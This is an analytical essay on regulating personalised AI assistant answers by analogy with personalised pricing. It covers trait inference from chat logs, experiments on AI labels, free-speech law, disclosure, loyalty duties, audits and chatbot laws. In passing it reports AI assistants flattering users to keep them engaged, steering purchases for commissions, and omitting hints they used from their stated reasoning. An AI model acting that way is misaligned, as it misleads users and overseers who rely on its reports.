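A sale has a date and a price, whereas an assistant may influence someone through hundreds of small answers, each too minor to complain about. It can also collect more information about that person as it goes. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. On average, the first half of a history contained 52.2% of the messages that revealed something personal, so users kept revealing things at nearly the same rate in the second half.

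Memory may speed this up. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing loop in which one disclosure to an assistant with lasting memory leads to others. Every five sessions, the researchers had a model try to infer 24 facts about the user from the accumulated summaries of past conversations.

But overcharging can build up too. An extra $8 a month on a subscription comes to $96 a year, and regulators already add small losses together. There is also no good evidence yet that an assistant's influence grows over months.

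A long relationship also leaves a record that may reveal a bias. Suppose an assistant should reassure a worried user in half of all borderline cases, but its training makes it do so in 55%. Over 20 such conversations, that is one extra reassurance, which could easily be chance. Over 600, it is 30 extra, about two and a half times the typical chance variation. The user's logs could then be evidence of a bias that no single answer would show, if somebody kept them and reviewers could agree on which cases were borderline.

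### Traits in the user's own words

A shop can remove the postcode from its pricing formula, but an assistant has to read the user's question, which often reveals something about the user. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Only 1.5% of those messages revealed the user's age and 0.3% their gender, while a quarter concerned work or education.

They then removed messages in which people described their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and tested what Meta's Llama 3.3 70B could infer from the rest of 1,057 users' histories. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and reflect both how often the model's guesses were right and how many members of each group it found.

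| Trait | Llama's score | Score for always guessing the commonest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of the person's messages. For age, it typically needed 70%. Country was somewhat easy to predict because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, but the model could also predict less obvious traits. Among 212 Indian users who also shared their Google and YouTube histories, ChatGPT conversations best predicted age, education and voting preference, while Google searches were better for gender and income.

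The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It recognised only half of the women as women, placed nearly half of the Pakistani users in another country, and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. An assistant that tailored its answers to such guesses would give many people advice meant for someone else.

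These results show what a model can infer when asked, but they don't show that assistants routinely make such inferences before answering. A trait can still affect an answer without the assistant writing down a guess about it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* found that wording hinting at a person's identity was enough to change a recommended salary.

Forbidding inference altogether would sometimes be dangerous, because an assistant should respond to signs that a user may be suicidal. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites studies in which models detected depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from people's writing, and adds that ordinary remarks about work, relationships and housing can together reveal what someone never states. An assistant shouldn't use signs of suicidal thoughts to sell a subscription,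 so a rule would have to address what the assistant does with an inference.

Deleting data was never a complete solution for prices either, since other details can act as proxies for a postcode. Investigators can test both prices and answers by changing one detail about the person and seeing how the result changes. For an assistant, that detail may be the user's wording rather than an entry in a database.

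### Does a label weaken the influence?

A parent who learns that a price is personalised can still decline to buy, but a user may learn that an assistant was trying to persuade her only after she has heard its arguments.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people talking to a chatbot know it is an AI. Knowing this seems to do little to weaken persuasion, though it may be useful for other reasons. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11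 points, which could easily have been chance.

Earlier findings were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI. But how persuasive people say a message is can differ from how much it changes their minds.

Telling people that a message is tailored to them may not help much either. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed British participants real political advertisements, some of which matched their personality. A pop-up on some of the matched ones said that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you". In three studies of 432 to 669 people each, participants rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive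 than the others, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. The studies did not measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

A more specific notice can work better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the notice varied:

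| Notice | Increase in support, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Participants learned almost nothing from the plain label, since at least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to an AI. The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide its goal. That order may have made people especially suspicious, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the stated goal. A company with a blander notice might not get the same result.

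Warnings about flattery seem to have less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a real conflict to a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but had no reliable effect on whether they thought they were in the right or were willing to repair the relationship. The researchers suggest that people may still take comfort in feeling understood even when they accept the warning in principle. In the experiments by Salvi and colleagues, labels on sponsored books also had no significant effect on what people chose.

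Price notices have a poor record too. The OECD's laboratory experiments found that they had no significant effect on purchases. The flattery experiment suggests that a warning can discourage some people from returning, which would limit the assistant's future influence on them. The remaining difference is that a conversation may still affect a user after she leaves it, whereas a shopper who leaves before paying loses nothing.

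### Are a chatbot's answers protected speech?

A law that limits prices regulates conduct, but a law that limits how an AI system tailors its answers regulates words. American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and the case later settled. The question has come up again in a suit against OpenAI by a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI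 In Shooting Suit*).

Companies can claim free speech protection without arguing that a machine has rights. At a Washington discussion transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Corbin Barthold of the trade association NetChoice argued that users have a right to receive information and that developers express themselves through a model's design. He counted how readily a model agrees with people as part of that design, so in his view a law against sycophancy would regulate expression. Megan Iorio of EPIC said that some design choices are expressive but many are not.

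A ruling about social media supports Iorio's distinction. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block key parts of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform promotes cat videos because its software predicts that someone will watch them, whereas a decision to remove posts about self-harm expresses a value judgement.

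By that reasoning, flattery that a model learned because it kept users talking would have a weak claim to protection, and a refusal to praise a dangerous plan would have a stronger one. But Davila's ruling was preliminary and concerned children's feeds, and a chatbot writes its own sentences instead of ranking other people's posts. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects to a rule that protects blocking speech but not recommending it. This objection matters more for an assistant because recommending is a large part of giving advice.

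Disclosure rules face the same uncertainty. A federal judge upheld New York's requirement to notify customers about personalised prices, but another blocked, on free-speech grounds, Montana's ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). Political speech gets the strongest protection, so a disclosure rule for tailored political answers would probably be harder to defend than one for tailored prices.

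### Governor Hochul's veto

On 20 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a New York bill that would have made AI companies warn users on screen that a system's output "may be inaccurate". As Campbell reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), legislators introduced the bill after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several of them, and it passed almost unanimously. Hochul objected that the bill would have covered every generative AI system, including those producing art or fiction that nobody expects to be factual, and might have violated free-speech protections.

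Her point about scope is reasonable. The notice about personalised prices applies only when a seller used personal data to set the price, whereas a warning about accuracy would make little sense beside a poem. But a veto is not a court ruling, and trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for this one. The bill's sponsor, Clyde Vanel, hopes to agree on a new version next year. The experiments on labels suggest that such a general warning would have changed little anyway, and ChatGPT already shows one.

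New York has accepted narrower rules. In October it banned certain chatbot behaviour towards children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Four days after the veto, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*, 2026).

### Answers that sell nothing

In Europe, the more immediate obstacle is that consumer law covers only commercial practices. Sibony and colleagues describe the proposed Digital Fairness Act as regulating how businesses treat consumers, online and offline, so it would keep that limit. It would count continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, but it would do little for someone who falls out with his brother or changes his vote because of a chatbot's advice.

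However, many tailored answers are used to sell something. If an operator earns a commission on sales of a thermometer, the assistant's recommendation of it is part of a commercial practice, and in the United States the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The free-speech objection is therefore weakest for the answers that most resemble personalised prices. European rules on discrimination and data protection can apply even when nobody buys anything.

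### Which differences defeat the comparison?

A regulator who could see every conversation, every inference and the answer each user would have received without tailoring would avoid most of the trouble with baselines, at least for complaints about one feature of an answer. The regulator could also trace influence over months and tell when a trait had changed the advice. These three differences therefore make rules harder to apply, but they don't make pricing a bad precedent. The same is true of the weakness of labels, which is a reason to write better notices or to limit the conduct itself, as some states have done with prices.

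Even with perfect information, giving everyone the same answer would not be desirable. The bans on personalised prices therefore cannot be a model for answers in general, but this objection does not rule out insurance law's test of whether there is a good reason to treat people differently.

Pricing law also wouldn't help the regulator decide whether to judge an AI assistant's influence by what people wanted before the assistant influenced them or by what they wanted afterwards. If the assistant costs someone money, the regulator can measure the loss in dollars, as in a pricing case, but pricing law offers no way to measure the harm when the assistant changes someone's politics or ends a friendship.

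The comparison could also fail in the United States because of free speech protections, but mainly for political and personal answers. A recommendation that earns the AI system's operator a commission is much closer to a price.

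## How could rules for tailored AI answers be built?

An AI assistant recommends a $28 thermometer to a parent partly because its records show that she has a newborn, and its operator earns a commission if she buys it. A legislator could require the operator to tell her this, to ignore the fact that she has a baby, or to let her see the advice the assistant would give a user it has no records on. Most such rules have a counterpart in pricing law, and a few will soon apply to chatbots that children use.

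### Disclose the aim and the data

The FTC's pricing proposal would require sellers to tell buyers that a price is personalised, on what basis and from what types of data. Under a similar rule for AI answers, an assistant recommending a product to a parent would have to disclose "We earn a commission on this product" and "We chose it partly because you have a baby." The parent could then give the advice less weight, or ask again with memory switched off.

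The operator can easily supply the first fact because it knows who pays it. The second is harder. An assistant may draw on dozens of details in one reply, and few people would read a list of them all, so the rule should cover only details that changed the recommendation. Asking the model to name those details is unreliable. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an operator would be safer basing the notice on its own contracts, logs and tests.

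A disclosure rule should require notices to state the AI system's aim in plain words. The main objection to such a rule is that notices often change little, as the experiments with labels on sponsored books suggest. But their wording matters, since in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment a notice of the chatbot's aim and instructions worked where a label that only identified it as AI did not.

### Limit what the system may infer

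New Jersey lets a grocer give all teachers a discount under published rules, but bars it from giving one customer a secret discount based on what it infers about her. The equivalent rule for an AI assistant would let it use traits that users volunteer, but ban it from tailoring answers to sensitive traits that it infers, such as illness or religion.

The EU's GDPR already restricts the use of sensitive data, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that this includes data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, such as a spouse's name that reveals someone's sexual orientation. Being a parent is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive traits, so legislators who wanted to protect new parents would have to add it.

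People also share facts for a particular purpose. A parent who mentions her baby when asking for a feeding schedule isn't offering that fact for use in a sales pitch. New Jersey bars sellers from reusing data collected for a permitted discount for another purpose without consent, and the same limit would make sense for an assistant's memory.

A rule against using inferences about users would make assistants ask more questions and give more generic answers. Asking "Is this for a baby?" is a small burden, and may work better than guessing. A more serious objection is that conversation has no clear line between what people state and what they imply. "She's three weeks old and won't stop crying" states the baby's age but only suggests that the writer is a parent. Assistants also need to notice signs of suicidal thoughts, so the rule would work better if it banned particular uses of inferences,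 such as selling or persuading, and allowed their use for safety.

### Forbid the exploitation of vulnerability

The closest pricing rule is Article 13 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which protects only buyers the trader knows are minors or vulnerable. BEUC, the European consumer federation, wants a ban on any personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities. Article 5 of the AI Act already bans some exploitation by AI systems, but only where significant harm is likely.

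A rule for assistants could forbid operators from using signs of fear, grief, exhaustion or loneliness to increase how much people spend or how long they use the assistant. It could apply even if the operator did not know what the signs meant. The assistant could still calm a frightened parent or tell her to call a doctor.

This would place little burden on honest operators, although some might make their assistants brisk with anyone who seems upset, as a precaution. The main difficulty is proof. A useful warning and a manipulative story may contain the same facts, and the system may hold no record that the parent was afraid. BEUC proposes that businesses should have to prove compliance once consumers point to possible misconduct. That would help because the operator, unlike the parent, can rerun the conversation without the assistant's sales instructions. But a small shop that rents its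 chatbot from another company might be unable to prove anything about it.

### Offer an untailored version

A shopper who dislikes personal offers can usually still pay the list price. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a similar option for recommendations. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. For each recommendation system, they must offer at least one version that does not use profiling. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law has a comparable rule for automated marketing.

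An "untailored" answer from an assistant could be one that uses the current conversation but no stored memory, account details or inferences from earlier chats. ChatGPT's temporary chats are already close to this. The answer would still have to respond to the user's question, which may itself reveal a good deal. A more useful design would put a button under each recommendation that shows what a user with no history would get. The parent could then compare the two, whereas none of the pricing notices gives her a baseline.

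Running the model twice takes more computing, but only when someone asks for the second answer. The larger problem is that most people don't change their settings, and companies can make the untailored option awkward to use. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court of first instance ordered Meta to make the feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram easier to reach, and to stop switching users back to the profiled ones. BEUC goes further and wants apps and websites to leave personalisation off until the user asks for it. That default suits shopping better than medical advice, where the untailored answer might omit the warning about young babies.

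An operator could also let the untailored version get worse, just as a shop can raise its list price to push people into a loyalty scheme. If the operator earns a commission on every sale, a parent who switches tailoring off may get the same biased advice as everyone else.

### Owe the user loyalty

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer, compared data companies to doctors and lawyers in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). All three learn a lot about people who depend on them but know little about them. He argued that some of these companies should therefore owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the duty of loyalty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their rule would bar companies that people trust with their data from using it, or designing their products, in ways that conflict with those people's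 best interests.

The duty would let an assistant recommend the $28 thermometer if it was the best choice for a newborn, but not because of the commission. It would also cover advice that doesn't involve a sale. A chatbot that told a man he had done nothing wrong, because people who hear this come back more often, would be putting its developer's interests ahead of his.

Financial advice is a better model than pricing law for rules on conflicts of interest, because nobody expects a shop to try to save its customers money. The nearest equivalent in pricing law is the ban on gatekeepers favouring their own products. In financial advice, by contrast, Britain has barred investment advisers since the end of 2012 from taking commission on the products they recommend to ordinary clients.

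A duty of loyalty would cost operators some of their income, and free services might start to charge. Lina Khan and David Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, which would conflict with a duty to users if the company makes its money from their data. Many doctors at for-profit hospitals face the same conflict, so the objection doesn't rule out a duty of loyalty. But a statute would have to make clear that the duty to users comes first.

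A duty of loyalty could also lead to paternalism. An assistant might hide the $28 thermometer because it had estimated that the parent couldn't afford it. A narrower duty would avoid this by forbidding the company to put its own interests above the user's, without inviting it to decide what the user's interests are.

Balkin argued that free-speech law leaves more room to regulate what professionals do with clients' information than what strangers say in public. If American courts applied this reasoning to AI assistants, a duty of loyalty to users might survive challenges that defeated other limits on AI answers.

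### Compare the answers different people get

Volunteers in the Instacart investigation filled identical baskets at the same time and compared the prices. A paired-profile audit does something similar with an assistant, sending the same request under different user profiles:

1. Fix the questions. The auditor writes down the exact wording beforehand, along with what would count as a worse answer.
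2. Vary the profile. The auditor sets up accounts that differ in one fact, such as having a newborn. It helps to supply the fact in more than one way, because a stored memory and a passing remark can have different effects.
3. Repeat every request, including many runs with no profile, to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
4. Compare the content. The auditor counts correct facts, warnings and mentions of cheaper products, and records the price of whatever the assistant recommends.
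5. Look for a good reason. The auditor puts the relevant need into the question for a user with no profile, and checks whether this explains the difference.

The numbers in the following example are invented. An auditor asks how to check for a fever and which thermometer to buy, and the assistant recommends either a $20 model or a $28 one. Each column covers 200 runs.

| | No profile | No profile, repeated | No profile, newborn mentioned in the question | New-parent profile |
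| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct temperature for a fever | 98% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Warning about babies under three months | 41% | 44% | 96% | 97% |
| Mentions the $20 model | 88% | 85% | 86% | 52% |
| Recommends the $28 model | 31% | 34% | 35% | 68% |
| Average recommended price | $22.48 | $22.72 | $22.80 | $25.44 |

The first two columns differ by up to three points even though nothing has changed. With 200 runs in each column, a gap of less than about ten points could easily be chance.

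The parent gets the warning far more often than a user with no profile, but so does anyone who mentions a newborn, so the baby's age explains that difference. The age doesn't explain the higher price, because even when the question mentions a newborn, the assistant recommends the $28 model 35% of the time without a profile and 68% of the time with the stored one. The profile also adds $2.64 to the average recommended price. The auditor still can't tell whether the cause is a commission or something the model learned in training. Finding out would mean rerunning the test without the operator's instructions, which requires the operator's help.

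A fuller audit with 50 questions and 10 profiles would need 100,000 answers if each combination were run 200 times. Software can collect them, but another AI model would probably have to grade them, with people checking a sample. The results would go out of date when the developer changed the model. An auditor who compared 100 features at the usual 5% significance level would expect about five false alarms.

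Companies might recognise the test accounts and treat them better, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Others might ignore the duty. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, but it gives them much discretion over whether their tools are covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18.

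### The new parent under each rule

The table shows whether each rule would catch five kinds of misconduct towards the parent. For an audit, "yes" means it would detect the problem.

| What the assistant does | Disclosure | Limits on inference | Vulnerability rule | Untailored version | Loyalty | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends the $28 model to everyone for a commission | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
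| Infers from an order of formula that she has a baby, and hides the $20 model | Yes | If parenthood counts as sensitive | Only if she is vulnerable | If she compares the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Frightens her into buying at three in the morning | Only the aim | No, if she said she was afraid | Yes | No | Yes | If it tests frightened users |
| Reassures her wrongly because users reward reassurance | Hard to put in a notice | No | If it keeps her using the service | Partly | Yes | Yes |
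| Suggests a lower salary because it infers that she is a mother | Yes | If parenthood counts as sensitive | No | If she compares the answers | Yes | Yes |

A duty of loyalty covers all of these cases because it is the broadest rule, but its breadth also makes it the hardest to apply. A court would need evidence that the assistant had served someone else's interests. Audits could supply some of that evidence, but an audit that compares answers across user profiles would miss a commission that biases every answer equally. A disclosure rule easily covers that case, and a regulator can check the operator's contracts for evidence.

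The rules also differ in their effect on good advice. If the assistant has only inferred that there is a baby, a strict limit on inference would block the warning about fever. An audit would flag the warning as a difference between users' answers, and the auditor would have to recognise that it was justified.

### What chatbot laws require

Twelve American states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The laws below mostly concern suicide, children, and whether users know they are talking to a machine.

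| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | All users of AI companions | Regular AI notices and a suicide protocol |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | All users of companion chatbots | An AI notice if users might be misled, and a suicide protocol |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Everyone | Chatbot users must know that they are dealing with AI |
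| New York's limits for children | Signed on 28 October 2026, effective 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | A ban on 12 features |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed on 10 September 2026, most duties start on 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | Memory off by default, limits on flattery and advertising |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025, comments closed in January 2026 | Users of AI that simulates a personality and interacts emotionally | No emotional manipulation, reminders after two hours |

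New York's law for children comes closest to regulating tailored answers. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) forbids flattery, sycophancy and emotional appeals. It also bars chatbots from using health or personal information that a child revealed more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. The ban covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which seems to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. A company must check users' ages before offering the banned features to adults, and faces penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

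The limit on memory is easy to apply because nobody has to prove a motive or reconstruct the answer the child would otherwise have received. But it also blocks helpful uses of memory. An assistant could not remind a 15-year-old on Tuesday about the nut allergy he mentioned on Monday, and a 17-year-old mother would have to tell it about her baby each time she used it.

Industry groups opposed the bill. Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, called its definitions vague and subjective and wanted it to cover only children under 13. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objected that an earlier version covered tutoring tools and shopping assistants. The version the legislature passed exempts chatbots that can discuss only customer service. Vagueness remains a fair criticism, since an assistant that tells a child "good question" might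 count as flattering her. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

California's SB 1119 is more flexible. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against praise that is "disproportionate to the context", and lets a parent turn memory on. By default, a child may chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. OpenAI supported the act (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

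The act's advertising rule could also be a model for protecting adults. In a chat, a company may not use a child's personal information to target advertisements at the child, but it may respond to an interest in a product that the child expresses during the session, provided it doesn't use that interest to build a profile. Under such a rule, a parent who asked about thermometers could see an advertisement for one, but the company couldn't use her apparent anxiety to choose it. The act's duty to prevent improper advertising in chats exempts recommendations that the user explicitly requests, which could let through a recommendation with a hidden commission.

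SB 1119 also requires independent audits, with the first due by 2029. Auditors must describe a company's policies, internal controls and testing, but the act does not require them to compare the answers that different children get. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Families can sue for financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000 per child, so repeated $8 overcharges would rarely qualify.

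The act may also leave a six-month gap in the special duties towards known minors. It deletes SB 243's version of these duties, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties begin six months later. SB 243's general rules will remain, but they exclude chatbots used solely for customer service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. A shop's thermometer chatbot would therefore usually fall outside both states' laws.

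In Europe, Article 50 of the AI Act also requires companies that use emotion-recognition systems to tell the people exposed to them. But the Act defines such systems as ones that use biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. The rule could therefore cover a voice assistant that detected panic in a parent's voice, but it would not cover one that detected the same panic in her typed messages.

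China's draft is broader in one respect, since it would protect adults as well as children from manipulation. It would bar providers from using algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from making dependence a design goal. The final measures may differ.

American adults must rely mainly on general consumer law. The Associated Press reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

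### What developers promise

OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 rests on five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces, and has a new part on memory and context. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, summarises that part. Models should:

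- distinguish what a user said from what they inferred
- use context only when it helps, and not "merely because it is available"
- follow explicit instructions over preferences inferred from context
- answer questions about how they used context fully and accurately

Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. They could more easily check whether a system meets this demanding standard if they could see an untailored answer beside the tailored one.

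The Spec also warns against both flattery and paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model fails people where they most need it if it "optimizes for immediate approval", and undermines their agency if it privately decides what they really want. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's red lines are unchanged. In an earlier version of the Spec, which CSDN reposted, these include a promise not to let anyone use the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

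Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and relevant appeals to emotion, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign. Claude should also not be sycophantic or encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not turn it against their own users, for example by having it create false urgency. These rules amount to a limited duty of loyalty, which would prohibit Claude from using a frightening sales pitch on a user at three in the morning.

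Both companies can change these documents, and neither gives users a direct way to enforce them. But the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deception. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that some of its commitments concern the company's intentions in training. Those intentions matter here because outsiders can't detect a hidden aim from a single answer.

OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It reports compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80% range for later GPT-5 models, based on its own tests of text conversations against an earlier version of the Spec.

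Independent evidence is limited and getting old. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against each developer's own published rules, using AI models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The studies by Jain and colleagues on memory and sycophancy, and by Born and colleagues on salary advice, are narrower. OpenAI's new rules on memory are only five weeks old. A paired-profile audit could test several of them without the company's help.
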